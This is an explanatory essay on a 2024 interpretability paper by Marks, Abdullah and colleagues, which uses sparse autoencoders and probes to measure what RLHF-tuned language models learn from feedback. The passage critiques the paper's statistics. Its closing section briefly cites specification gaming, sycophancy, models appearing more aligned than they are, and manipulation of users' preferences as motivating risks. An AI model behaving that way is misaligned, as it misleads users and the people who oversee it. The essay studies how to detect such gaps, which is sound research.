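# Amirali Abdullah on what language models learn from human feedback

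## Abdullah, the project and the question it asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for further training a language model that can already predict text, so that it produces outputs people rate highly. The training acts on outputs, and an output can earn a high rating for more than one reason. If a tuned model earns high reward, has it learned the preferences behind the reward, or something else that happens to score well? Amirali Abdullah, a computer scientist who studies the internal workings of language models, and six co-authors took up this question in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024). They looked for the answer in the numbers a model computes as it processes a text.

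The project's main experiments used a reward that adds up sentiment scores for individual words, so a text full of cheerful words gets a higher reward than one full of gloomy words. A model trained on film reviews with this reward might learn to express approval. It might also learn to insert words like "great" wherever they fit, because the reward ignores the surrounding sentence. The word "great" adds the same amount in "hardly a great film" as in "a great film". Both behaviours could earn about the same reward on the training texts.

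Marks and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the word "precious" has a positive rating in the feedback data but registers as negative in the tuned model's internal activity. They call this kind of mismatch a divergence and set out to measure it. Because they measure it against the feedback signal itself, a model that has learned the signal perfectly will count as accurate even if the signal misrepresents the people who supplied it.

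### From nearest neighbours to language models

Abdullah came to this work from theoretical computer science. He received his doctorate in computing from the University of Utah in May 2016, under Suresh Venkatasubramanian. In his thesis, *Bounds for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms and Embeddings*, he studied how to build a data structure that finds the point in a large set closest to a new point, without measuring the distance to all of them. Much data analysis relies on solving this problem. An image search works this way if each picture becomes a point and similar pictures lie close together.

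Most of the theory had dealt with straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Abdullah worked on Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A Bregman divergence can give different values from A to B and from B to A, and it need not obey the triangle inequality, so the usual shortcuts fail. He and his co-authors found algorithms that work when the data satisfy a constraint, and proved lower bounds suggesting that the constraint reflects a real difficulty in the problem. They also showed that Euclidean search can run much faster than the worst case allows when the data have low-dimensional structure, as most real data do. The dblp computer science bibliography lists papers by Amir Abdullah from these years at STOC and FOCS, the two leading theory conferences.

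Nearest-neighbour methods depend on a representation in which distance matches the similarity one cares about. In the introduction to his thesis, Abdullah set aside the problem of constructing one, and added that Euclidean distance does not suit every case. Both points bear on the RLHF paper, in which a neural network supplies the representation. The paper treats the Euclidean distance between two sets of the network's internal numbers as a sign of how differently the model rates two texts, and much of its case depends on whether the distance does indicate that.

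dblp lists no publications by Abdullah between 2016 and 2023. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2023), with Abdullah as fourth author, published *PCMID*, a method for detecting several intentions in a single utterance, which a dialogue system needs when a customer asks for two things at once. The first paper from the RLHF project dates from October 2023 and is his earliest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

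The NeurIPS paper lists his affiliations as Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and the company Cynch.ai. He now works as an AI researcher at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, whose *Meet the team* page still lists the geometry of high-dimensional spaces among his interests. His first name appears as "Amir" in the paper and as "Amirali" in the thesis and the submission record on arXiv, the preprint server. dblp lists both names under one author, and Thoughtworks uses both in a single entry. The paper marks Luke Marks, Abdullah and Fazl Barez as equal contributors, and its arguments are the joint work of all seven authors.

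### Training on feedback

RLHF starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Usually, people compare or rate a sample of its outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then gives each text a numerical score in place of the people. It is separate from the language model, which has access to the scores but not to what produced them. The reward model doesn't have to be a network, and in the project's main experiments it is a short formula over a list of words that people had rated.

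Marks and colleagues used two training methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring completions become more likely, while limiting how far any one update can go. A model under this pressure can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. The training therefore subtracts a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned model's outputs and the base model's. In symbols, PPO here maximises

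$$\text{reward} - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\text{tuned model}\,\|\,\text{base model}),$$

and Marks and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty, at 0.5.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model without using a reward model to score responses. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one, with the base model as the reference point. Marks and colleagues used DPO for two tasks. One used pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless responses. The other used a dataset in which the preferred response is the more toxic of the two, so a successfully trained model would learn a preference that most developers train against.

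### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to things a person would recognise, such as negative sentiment or film titles. These directions are called features.

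A neuron, meaning one number in the list, often doesn't correspond to a single feature. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can store features along these directions, with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition, and it works well when any given text involves few of the features. Because each neuron then takes part in many features at once, looking at neurons one by one gives a muddled picture of the model.

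A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling the features apart. It is a small network that takes a vector of activations *x* and turns it into a list of feature strengths,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from those strengths, giving $\hat{x} = W_D f$. The training minimises the following loss, averaged over the sampled activations:

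$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction, and minimizing it keeps the autoencoder from discarding information. The sparsity penalty, $\alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$, is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant α, and minimizing it pushes most of those strengths to zero. A larger α gives sparsity more weight relative to reconstruction. If α is too low, the autoencoder can copy its input without separating anything, and if it is too high, real features disappear along with the noise. Marks and colleagues used 0.001 for all their models except GPT-Neo-125m, for which they used 0.0015.

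Each column of the decoder matrix $W_D$ is a direction in the original activation space. It is only a candidate feature, because nothing in the loss requires a direction to mean anything to a person. The paper calls $\hat{x}$ a "condensed" representation of the activations, but it has as many numbers as *x*. The sparse object is *f*, the list in the middle. The reconstruction leaves out whatever the few active features could not account for.

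The last tool is the probe, a simple model that learns to predict some property of a text from another model's activations. If a probe can distinguish praise from complaint using only the activations, they contain that information in an accessible form, but the model may not rely on it when it writes. Marks and colleagues train probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions to estimate the feedback a text would have received, and compare the estimates with the real feedback.

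### From reward model to learned feedback pattern

Marks and colleagues posted six versions of the paper to arXiv under three titles, as they changed their minds about what to call the thing they were studying.

| Posted | Title | Name for what the tuned model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* | Reward model |
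| 28 November 2023 | Same title | Implicit reward model |
| 5 and 7 February 2024 | *Beyond Training Objectives* | Implicit reward model |
| 19 August 2024 | *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* | Learned feedback pattern |
| 19 September 2025 | Same title | Learned feedback pattern |

The earliest wording appears in a LessWrong post that Marks, Abdullah and colleagues wrote while they were still working towards the paper. In it they refer to reward models that a language model learns during RLHF, as though the tuned model contained its own copy of the function that had scored it. This uses one name for both the external scorer and whatever the model took from it, and it assumes the answer to the project's question. The researchers found more features related to the training objective in the tuned model than in the base model, but conceded that they could not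 show the tuned model had properly internalised the reward model.

"Implicit reward model" cleared up the ambiguity and no longer suggested a separate scoring component inside the network. It still implied that the model had learned something in the form of a reward model, which would assign values to texts and could be compared with the original. The term also has a different meaning in work such as *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where it refers to a reward that every language model defines, whether or not anyone has tuned it on feedback.

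In April 2024 Abdullah opened several issues in *Interpreting-Reward-Models*, Apart Research's code repository for the project. He proposed training DPO models and autoencoders on the helpful-and-harmless data and on an "unalignment" dataset, and building contrasting examples for each. The August version has the new name and includes two DPO tasks along these lines. The name suits the added tasks because DPO does not use a reward model, so there is no scoring function for an implicit one to resemble.

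The new term, learned feedback pattern (LFP), is formally defined in a footnote of the preprint and in the main text of the NeurIPS version. For an input *X*, *H*(*X*, θ) denotes the activations of a tuned model with weights θ. The model's LFPs are the differences in *H*(*X*, θ) that result from training θ and improve the outputs' performance under the fine-tuning loss. This excludes anything the base model already had, as well as changes RLHF caused that don't improve performance.

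This name implies much less than either of the earlier ones. It does not require the tuned model to represent a reward, let alone pursue one. An understanding of what approval is would count as an LFP, and so would a crude habit of using the word "great" often. That breadth is useful because the authors can ask how faithful a pattern is to the feedback without assuming that it is faithful. Traces of the older idea remain in the NeurIPS paper's diagram of the method, where the quantity the probe predicts is still labelled "implicit reward".

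The author list changed along with the terms. The 2023 preprint names Marks, Abdullah, Luna Mendez, Rauno Arike, Philip Torr and Barez, who had overseen the work behind the LessWrong post. The NeurIPS version omits Mendez and adds Clement Neo and David Krueger.

The definition is hard to apply because it describes a difference between a model before and after training, and a base model that has read ordinary text can already distinguish praise from complaint. Finding sentiment in a tuned model's activations therefore doesn't show that RLHF put it there. The LessWrong post outlines an autoencoder that would compress one model's activations and rebuild them as if they came from the other, producing a dictionary of differences between the two. In one of his April issues, Abdullah asks for support for training on the difference in activations between base and "reward" models, by which he evidently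 means the tuned ones. The probes in the published paper take their input from the tuned model alone, though the 2023 experiments did compare the two models.

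## Comparing features before and after tuning

A learned feedback pattern is by definition a change caused by tuning, so the obvious way to look for one is to compare the model before and after. Marks and colleagues did this in the October 2023 version of their paper. They extracted separate lists of features from the base and tuned models, had GPT-4 describe each feature, and checked which list was more related to the reward. They used models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of small open models made for research.

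### A reward made of word scores

When the reward model is a neural network, nobody can write down exactly what it rewards, so it is hard to judge whether a tuned model has learned the reward correctly. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by using the VADER lexicon, a word list made for analysing the sentiment of social media posts. Each word's score is the average of ten people's ratings, on a scale from -4 to +4.

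During training, the model received the opening of a film review from the IMDb website and wrote a continuation. A script then added up the scores of all the words in the opening and the continuation, divided the sum by 5, and clipped the result to the range from -10 to 10:

$$R(s) = \max\left(-10,\ \min\left(10,\ \frac{1}{5}\sum_{w \in s} V(w)\right)\right)$$

Here *s* is the whole text and *V*(*w*) is the lexicon's score for the word *w*. Suppose the only listed words in a text are "loved" (2.9) and "great" (3.1). Their scores sum to 6.0, so the reward is 6.0/5 = 1.2. If "dreadful" (-1.9) replaces "great", the reward drops to 0.2. A text needs seventeen uses of "great" to reach the upper limit of 10. The researchers chose the divisor and the limits by trial and error, because PPO training collapsed when rewards could grow without bound.

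They also tuned Pythia-70m with a reward from a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, a small language model trained further to sort IMDb reviews into positive and negative. The reward was the classifier's score for "positive" before conversion into a probability. Such a classifier can take whole sentences into account, but its reward has no table of values to compare with the tuned model's features.

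### From changed layers to described features

Training autoencoders takes time, so the researchers used only five layers of each model. For each layer, they measured the Euclidean distance between every array of weights in the base model and the same array in the tuned model, added up the distances, and kept the five layers with the largest totals. These were mostly the deepest layers. The selection left out one of the six layers in Pythia-70m and 19 of the 24 in Pythia-410m.

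A large total identifies a layer whose weights moved a lot. That layer doesn't necessarily hold most of what the model learned, since a small change in an early layer can alter everything computed after it. Late in the project, Marks and colleagues tried the lowest layers and found that the autoencoders, their main tool, rebuilt those activations more accurately than activations from the most changed layers, which they had originally chosen to study. After one pass through the data, the normalised reconstruction error for Pythia-160m was 0.023 in the lowest layers and 0.053 in the most changed ones. For Pythia-70m the figures were 0.021 and 0.036.

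They trained two sparse autoencoders for each of the five layers in both the base and the tuned model, so comparing a base model with its tuned version required twenty autoencoders. The smaller autoencoder in each pair had as many features as the activation vector has numbers, and the larger had twice as many. An autoencoder's candidate features are together called its dictionary.

The contents of a dictionary vary with its size and from one training run to the next, so any single feature may be an accident of training. Following earlier work by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, the researchers kept the features that appeared in both dictionaries for a layer. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each feature *d* in one dictionary *D*, they found the most similar feature *d′* in the other dictionary *D′*.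 The average of these best matches is the mean max cosine similarity:

$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\ \max_{d' \in D'}\ \text{CosSim}(d, d')$$

The average is a single score for the pair of dictionaries. To choose individual features, the researchers ranked them by how close each one's best match was, then took the top ten per layer in the classifier experiment and the top thirty per layer in the word-score experiments.

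A match between two dictionaries is some evidence that a feature is real, but it is weaker than it seems because both autoencoders learn from the same activations and may make the same mistake. In the limitations section of the NeurIPS version, Marks and colleagues cite later findings that sparse autoencoders "can predictably learn features not present in their training data", or blends of several real features. A predictable error would tend to appear in both dictionaries and pass the test. The ranking also favours features that autoencoders recover easily, which may not be the ones that tuning changed.

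The method is also limited because it matches features only within one model. It doesn't pair a feature of the base model with its counterpart in the tuned model, so it can't show that a particular feature appeared, vanished or shifted. It can only compare the general character of two lists.

Marks and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe each selected feature. They ran the first 50 tokens of each review in the IMDb test set through the model and the autoencoder, picked the five reviews that activated the feature most, and asked GPT-4 what the feature seemed to respond to. The answers ranged from film titles and the beginnings of sentences to "hyphenated or broken-up words". They also describe a way to grade the answers, in which GPT-4 uses the description it wrote to predict the feature's activity, and the grade is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

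### More opinions about films

In the experiment with the classifier, 21 of the 50 descriptions for the tuned Pythia-70m mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 for the base model. Eight of the 21 were in layer 4, where a typical description was "identifying personal reactions or subjective statements about movies".

The difference is in the direction expected if tuning had given the model features related to its reward, but it is small for lists of this length. If both lists were random samples from models with the same share of such features, a gap of eight or more would occur about one time in ten.

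The count also depends on how one reads the descriptions. In layer 4, seven of the ten are plainly about opinions or reviews of films. A count of eight has to include a feature for either negative sentiment in general or "storytelling, movies, or cinematic narratives". Marks and colleagues describe the tuned model's 21 as mentioning "opinions or reviews" and the base model's 13 as "focused on sentiment", which sounds like a narrower category. Their appendix lists the descriptions for the tuned model only, so readers can't recount the 13.

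The classifier rewarded positive sentiment, yet only one of the 50 descriptions in the published list mentions a positive view of anything, while three mention negative sentiment or criticism. A feature for criticism could still help the model get a higher reward if the model uses it to avoid writing criticism. A description based on the texts that activate a feature can't show whether this happens, because it leaves out how the feature affects what the model writes.

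The authors themselves thought it highly improbable that a general-purpose base model would have 13 of 50 sampled features for opinions about films. GPT-4 had seen only how the features responded to film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions of any kind would look like one for negative opinions of films. They proposed using more varied texts in future.

This problem inflates both counts and doesn't by itself explain why the tuned model's count is higher. But the tuned model had also just been trained on film reviews, which might have raised its count whatever the reward was. Tuning another copy on the same reviews with a reward unrelated to sentiment would test this. Without such a comparison, the result is equally consistent with the model having learned to value approval and with it having become more specialised in film reviews.

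### Scoring the descriptions

In the word-score experiments the reward was a table, so a numerical comparison was possible. Marks and colleagues looked up the words of GPT-4's feature descriptions in the VADER lexicon and added up the absolute values of their scores. They reasoned that a model that had learned the table better should have more features related to it, whose descriptions should contain more words with strong scores.

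Marks and colleagues reported that the total rose after tuning in all three Pythia models, from 58.1 to 90.9, from 43.4 to 68.1, and from 58.5 to 80.6. The November 2023 version of the paper adds GPT-Neo-125m, another small open model, where the total rose from 101.2 to 111.0.

Each total covers 150 descriptions, one for each of thirty features from five layers. The largest increase, 32.8 points, equals about eleven more uses of a word as strong as "great" across all 150. A word can also add to the total without expressing sentiment. For example, GPT-4 described one feature in the classifier experiment as responding to proper nouns "like" Mexican and Texas. The VADER lexicon gives "like" a score of 1.5, so that description would count as evidence of sentiment.

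Ignoring the minus signs creates a larger difficulty. The scores for "great" and "dreadful" add up to 1.2 with their signs and 5.0 without them. Ignoring the signs is defensible, since a model that avoids gloomy words has to recognise them somehow, but a model that had come to favour gloomy words could show the same increase. The measure can therefore indicate that a model has more features concerned with sentiment, but not which sentiment it favours.

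Before any tuning, GPT-Neo's total was already higher than that of every tuned Pythia, so much of the total must come from something other than the reward. The researchers wrote that the score "could be a fairly primitive metric". They noted that a sample of 150 features might not represent the model, and that a few heavily used features could outweigh many others. They suggested weighting each description by how active its feature is on average.

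The texts the models wrote are more direct evidence that tuning had an effect. In the February 2024 version, Marks and colleagues reported the average VADER reward for 1,000 completions of review openings thirty tokens long. Tuning raised it from 0.26 to 2.07 for Pythia-70m, from -0.27 to 1.95 for Pythia-160m, and from 0.68 to 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. GPT-Neo had the smallest rise in both reward and description score. This gives the description score some support, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

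### Removing the labelled features

A feature can be present in a model, and respond to just the right texts, without affecting what the model writes. One way to check for an effect is to remove the feature and see whether the reward falls. Marks and colleagues added such a test in 2024, when they began using GPT-4's descriptions to validate their new probes.

GPT-4 also labelled each description as relevant or irrelevant to a plain statement of the tuning task, such as training the model to write completions with positive sentiment. The researchers sampled thirty features per layer, set those with relevant descriptions to zero, and measured the average reward again. The last column of the table shows the reward lost as a fraction of the reward that tuning had added.

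| Model | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model, labelled features removed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.26 | 2.07 | 1.96 | 6% |
| Pythia-160m | -0.27 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 12% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.68 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

When Marks and colleagues reported these results in February 2024, they wrote that the labelled features "might be related" to what the model had learned about the reward. Their conclusion was firmer, stating that removing the features demonstrates a correlation between GPT-4's output and performance on the task, and they kept that claim in the conclusion of the NeurIPS version. The cautious wording fits the results better, because removing the features made no difference to GPT-Neo and left the Pythia models with at least 88% of their gains.

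The small losses don't prove that GPT-4 chose the wrong features. The researchers drew on only thirty features per layer, and a network often has several ways of producing the same output, so other features may have made up for the missing ones. Most of what the models learned may also lie in features outside the sample or in layers without autoencoders.

The drops in reward also don't prove that GPT-4 chose well. Removing almost any set of features might damage a model's writing a little, and the published tables don't include a comparison with randomly chosen features. If removing thirty random features also lowered Pythia-160m's reward by 0.26 points, GPT-4's labels would have added nothing. The tables also don't show how much the average reward varies between samples of 1,000 completions, which matters most for the drop of 0.11 in Pythia-70m.

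The test depends on GPT-4's descriptions being accurate, and Marks and colleagues checked this with a small human study. They randomly selected 193 features from the Pythia-70m model tuned for positive sentiment. Two of the authors answered 40 questions each, without having seen the correct answers. Each question showed the five texts that most activated a feature, along with GPT-4's description of it and three descriptions of other features. They could pick one description or reject all four.

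One annotator picked GPT-4's description 67.5% of the time and the other 70%, where random choice among the four would give 25%. They rejected all four in 20% and 22.5% of cases, respectively, and agreed with each other on 87.5% of the questions. The paper concludes that the descriptions "at least somewhat correspond with human judgments". This is a fair reading, because the descriptions carry information about the texts, but none of the four seemed to fit for about a fifth of the features.

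The annotators did not check the yes-or-no labels used to decide which features to remove. A description such as "film-related content and reviews" can fit all five of its texts without showing whether the feature is related to writing positive texts.

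## Reading the feedback signal with probes

GPT-4's descriptions gave no numerical estimate of how a tuned model rates a particular word. In 2024 Marks and colleagues turned to probes, which do. They take a close match between a probe's estimates and the actual feedback to mean that the model has learned the feedback accurately, and a gap to mean that it has diverged. This interpretation holds only if the gaps come from the model and not from errors in the probe.

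### Building the training target

The method starts with triples of texts that differ mainly in the feedback they would receive, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The researchers searched IMDb reviews for passages containing a word from the VADER lexicon, then replaced that word with positive, neutral and negative words.

They ran each text through the tuned model and recorded the activations for the substituted word at the five layers that tuning had changed most. They passed each layer's activations through the smaller of its two autoencoders and joined the five outputs end to end. Call the resulting vector *A*(*x*). The activation delta is the distance between the vector for a positive or negative word and the vector for its neutral twin, with a minus sign added for negative words:

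$$\Delta_+ = \lVert A(x_+) - A(x_0) \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \Delta_- = -\lVert A(x_-) - A(x_0) \rVert_2$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with (1, 1) for "okay", (4, 5) for "great" and (-5, -7) for "awful". The vector for "great" differs from the one for "okay" by 3 and 4, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the delta is 5. The vector for "awful" differs by -6 and -8, so the distance is 10 and the delta is -10.

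The probe is a linear regression that has to predict these deltas. Its input is the vector for "great" or "awful" alone, without the neutral vector. In this example, the formula

$$\text{prediction} = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 1.5$$

gives the right answer for both words. If "boring" has the vector (-1, 1), the formula gives -2, which one can compare with the word's VADER score of -1.3. In the real experiment, the researchers first rescaled the deltas to the same range as the reward.

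The sign of a delta comes entirely from the dataset. If the dataset had listed "awful" as the positive word, its delta would be +10, whatever the model had learned. The size comes from the model, but it reflects every difference between two words, including differences unrelated to sentiment. Suppose the first number in each vector tracks sentiment and the second tracks word frequency. Then "great" differs from "okay" by 3 in sentiment and 4 in frequency, which gives a delta of 5. A word that differed by 4 in sentiment and 3 in frequency would have the same delta, despite its stronger sentiment.

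Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a few triples may contain such confounding differences, but argue that in a large and varied dataset, only the contrasted property will fit both the labels and the inputs. This argument is reasonable for the signs but weaker for the sizes, because irrelevant differences add to a distance whichever way they point, so they never cancel out.

### Features or reconstructions

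The paper is inconsistent about what the probe takes as input. Its equations use the autoencoder's output, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, but the caption to a plot of the inputs says "sparse autoencoder features", which suggests the list of feature strengths, *f*. The guide to Apart Research's code doesn't settle the question. It mentions training a linear approximation of the model's implicit reward, but the scripts it lists are for tuning models and training autoencoders.

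The choice between the feature strengths *f* and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ makes little difference to what a linear probe can predict. The smaller autoencoder has as many features as the activation vector has numbers, and it computes $\hat{x}$ from *f* by a fixed linear formula. Unless some of its feature directions are redundant, a linear probe can make the same predictions from either.

The choice affects the distances, and therefore the training targets. It also affects how easy the probe is to interpret. A probe trained on *f* has one weight per feature, so we can see which features raise its estimate, whereas a probe trained on $\hat{x}$ has one weight per neuron, and neurons are the hard-to-interpret units that the autoencoder was supposed to replace.

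### Ranking the words in the lexicon

Marks and colleagues compared the probes' estimates with the lexicon using Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It considers every possible pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word higher. If they agree on *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for opposite rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. The table also shows how often each probe gave a word the right sign.

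| Probe | Kendall's tau | p-value | Pairs in the right order | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 52% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 55% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 51% | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | -0.037 | 0.55 | 48% | not reported | not reported |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the estimates were unrelated to the lexicon. Only the result for Pythia-160m passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper calls that correlation "strongly significant" and later "high". With three models tested, the probability that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.014 by luck is about 4%, so the result is probably not a fluke. But a tau of 0.093 is not high, since it means the probe put 55% of the pairs in the right order,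 compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The GPT-Neo probe's tau was closer to zero than that of the untrained probe, whose weights were random.

The paper's example of a divergence, the word "precious", also comes from GPT-Neo. The probe estimated its score as -0.81, while the lexicon lists 2.7. In a published sample of eleven words, only the estimate for "precious" has the wrong sign. The probe estimated 2.0 for "loved" (2.9 in the lexicon), 1.0 for "great" (3.1), and -2.29 for "bad" (-2.5).

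The paper attributes a mismatch like this to the model's failure to learn that the word is positive. The probe could equally be at fault. It gives the wrong sign to about 24% of positive words, so one error among the sample's six positive words is unsurprising. Critics also use "precious" as an insult for affected films, and a base model could have picked up that use from ordinary text. It would help to know whether tuning made GPT-Neo write "precious" more often. If it did, the model had learned that the word was rewarded, regardless of the probe's estimate.

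### Good signs and poor rankings

The sign accuracies are hard to reconcile with the rankings. A probe that gets most signs right will place most positive words above most negative ones, and this alone should produce a respectable tau. Let *q* be the share of words that are negative, and let *a* and *b* be the sign accuracies for positive and negative words. If the probe ranks words at random whenever it gives them the same sign, then

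$$\tau \approx 2q(1-q)(a + b - 1)$$

Here 2*q*(1 - *q*) is the share of pairs that contain one positive and one negative word, and *a* + *b* - 1 is the expected tau within those pairs.

The paper doesn't report *q*, but it does report a separate test on negative words only. The same tau has a smaller p-value when it comes from more words, so one can estimate the number of words in each test from the published taus and p-values. The estimates are roughly 310 to 420 words for the full test and 125 to 150 for the negative-only test, which puts *q* at about 0.4. The formula then gives a tau of 0.29 for GPT-Neo and 0.35 for both Pythia models, several times the reported values.

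This rough estimate assumes that the researchers measured signs and rankings on the same words. If they did, something must have cancelled out the agreement that the signs produce. The negative words can't have cancelled it, because their tau was slightly positive in all three models (0.02 for Pythia-70m, 0.104 for Pythia-160m and 0.097 for GPT-Neo, none significant at the 0.05 level). For Pythia-160m, the probe would therefore have had to put nearly nine in ten pairs of positive words in the wrong order.

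An appendix makes the discrepancy larger by listing GPT-Neo's estimates for thirty words, which alone give a tau of about 0.5, compared with 0.023 for the full set. The appendix calls them random samples, but most are pairs of opposites, such as "friend" and "foe" or "won" and "lost", so the words look hand-picked. The agreement with the lexicon comes almost entirely from the signs of the estimates, 28 of which are right. The estimates rank the sixteen positive words no better than chance. For example, they give "masterpiece" 1.3 and "like" 1.9, while the lexicon gives them 3.1 and 1.5.

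Neither the paper nor the guide to the code explains the gap. The two measurements may cover different words, or one set of figures may contain a mistake. Until someone finds the cause, neither set is reliable evidence of what the models learned.

Marks and colleagues offer reasons for the weak correlations. The probe has to estimate a graded reward for single words from only five layers, and its training data are unbalanced. They write that a linear model might fail at this even if the language model had learned the lexicon accurately. They also suggest that the tuned models may not have learned the finer gradations. As evidence, they show that the probe's errors for Pythia-160m are smaller for words that the tuned model writes more often.

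If the language model failed to learn the gradations, the probe's errors are the divergence the study was meant to measure, but if the probe is too weak for the task, its errors show nothing about the model. The plot doesn't show which explanation is correct. Words that the tuned model writes often are probably common in film reviews too, which would give the probe more examples to learn from.

### Helpful models and toxic models

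The researchers also gave the probe a much easier task, classifying a text as positive or negative. They used DPO to tune four models, once on the helpful-and-harmless data and once on the toxic data. Three were the small models from the word-level experiment. The fourth was a version of Gemma-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters, that had already been trained to follow instructions.

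For the triples, they had another language model, LLaMA-3-8b, grade texts from the helpful-and-harmless test set for toxicity, danger and bias on a scale from 1 to 5. They generated positive, neutral or negative rewrites of each text, depending on its grade. For the models tuned on toxic data, they swapped the positive and negative texts.

The feedback in these texts doesn't depend on any single word, so Marks and colleagues averaged the activation deltas over all the tokens. They used the average to label each text's activations as positive or negative, then trained a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions, to predict the label. Its accuracy on test data was at least 99.80% for every model and task, and 100% for Pythia-160m on the helpful-and-harmless task. The researchers conclude that their probes can learn a model's feedback patterns from five layers.

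These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A distance can't be negative, so the average is positive for every text on the positive side of a triple and negative for every text on the negative side. The probe is therefore learning to reproduce the dataset's own labels, which don't depend on what the tuned model prefers. To do that, it only has to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

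In the toxic task, for example, swapping the two labels reverses the weights of a logistic regression and leaves its accuracy unchanged. A probe on a model tuned to be harmless could therefore learn the toxic task's labels as well as those of its own task. One would expect near-perfect scores for both kinds of model if all of them could recognise toxic text, even if DPO had taught them nothing.

A base model can very likely recognise toxic text already, so a control should train the same probe on the model before tuning. If that probe also scored 99.9%, there would be no reason to credit the tuning. The published tables don't include this comparison for either experiment. The untrained baseline in the word-level experiment replaced the probe's weights with random ones, so it tests the effect of training the probe rather than the effect of tuning the language model.

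The authors also examined the probe's inputs for GPT-Neo with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. A single direction accounted for 97% of the variation, and the positive and negative texts differed mainly along it. The authors take this as evidence that the inputs have enough structure to support accurate classification. It could also mean that the texts differ in something cruder than harmfulness. If many negative texts were originals and many positive ones were rewrites, or the reverse, a probe could succeed by detecting LLaMA's style.

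### Checking the probes against GPT-4's labels

Marks and colleagues ran an independent check on the word-level probes using the features that GPT-4 had labelled as relevant to the tuning task. They measured how often these features were active on inputs for which a probe predicted an activation delta above 3, meaning strongly positive feedback. The features were active on 19.0% of these inputs in Pythia-70m, 19.7% in Pythia-160m and 13.9% in GPT-Neo, compared with 9.1%, 4.1% and 4.2% for the average feature in the same models.

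The paper summarises this as "between two and three times as likely", which understates it, since the ratio for Pythia-160m is nearly five. The probes and GPT-4 seem to identify some of the same features, but the comparison lacks strongly negative inputs. A feature for film reviews in general would be active on both praise and complaints, and GPT-4 might well label it as relevant.

The average feature is also a weak baseline, because GPT-4 described only the best-matched features, which may be more active than most on any text. The described features that GPT-4 labelled irrelevant would be a fairer comparison. The test also leaves out the probe's weights, so a feature could be active whenever the probe's estimate is high and still contribute nothing to that estimate.

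### The limitations the authors state

Most of the limitations the paper lists concern interpretation. If an autoencoder produces spurious or blended features, a probe could link positive feedback to something the model doesn't use. Marks and colleagues write that this is "not detrimental" to their results, because probes trained on the raw activations would still support their main claims. They don't report results for such probes. Those results would also have shown how much information about the feedback the autoencoders discard.

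They call the lack of a mechanistic explanation a significant limitation. The method can pick out features that accompany a positive or negative signal, but it can't explain how those features relate to one another or affect the feedback expected for a text. They suggest that future researchers study circuits, groups of connected features that carry out a computation together, to find such an explanation.

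## The case for interpretability as a check on RLHF

Marks and colleagues measure divergence because they think it could become dangerous. They state their reasoning most fully in *Beyond Training Objectives*, the February 2024 version of the paper:

1. RLHF could turn one base model into many different tuned models that earn about the same reward.
2. The reward a model earns therefore can't show whether it has internalised the reward model or is only superficially aligned with it.
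3. A mismatch could do more harm as developers deploy more capable models.
4. If developers could measure mismatches and explain them in terms people understand, they could reduce the harm and would know better when to intervene.

In 2023 Marks and colleagues motivated the project with specification gaming (scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend), sycophancy, and models that appear more aligned than they are. In the February 2024 version they cite two broader risks, manipulation of users' preferences and catastrophic outcomes as models approach human capabilities. They keep both in the NeurIPS paper but no longer state that many models could earn the same reward. The argument still needs that premise, because if only one kind of model could earn a high reward, developers would only need to check the reward.

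### What behaviour can't show

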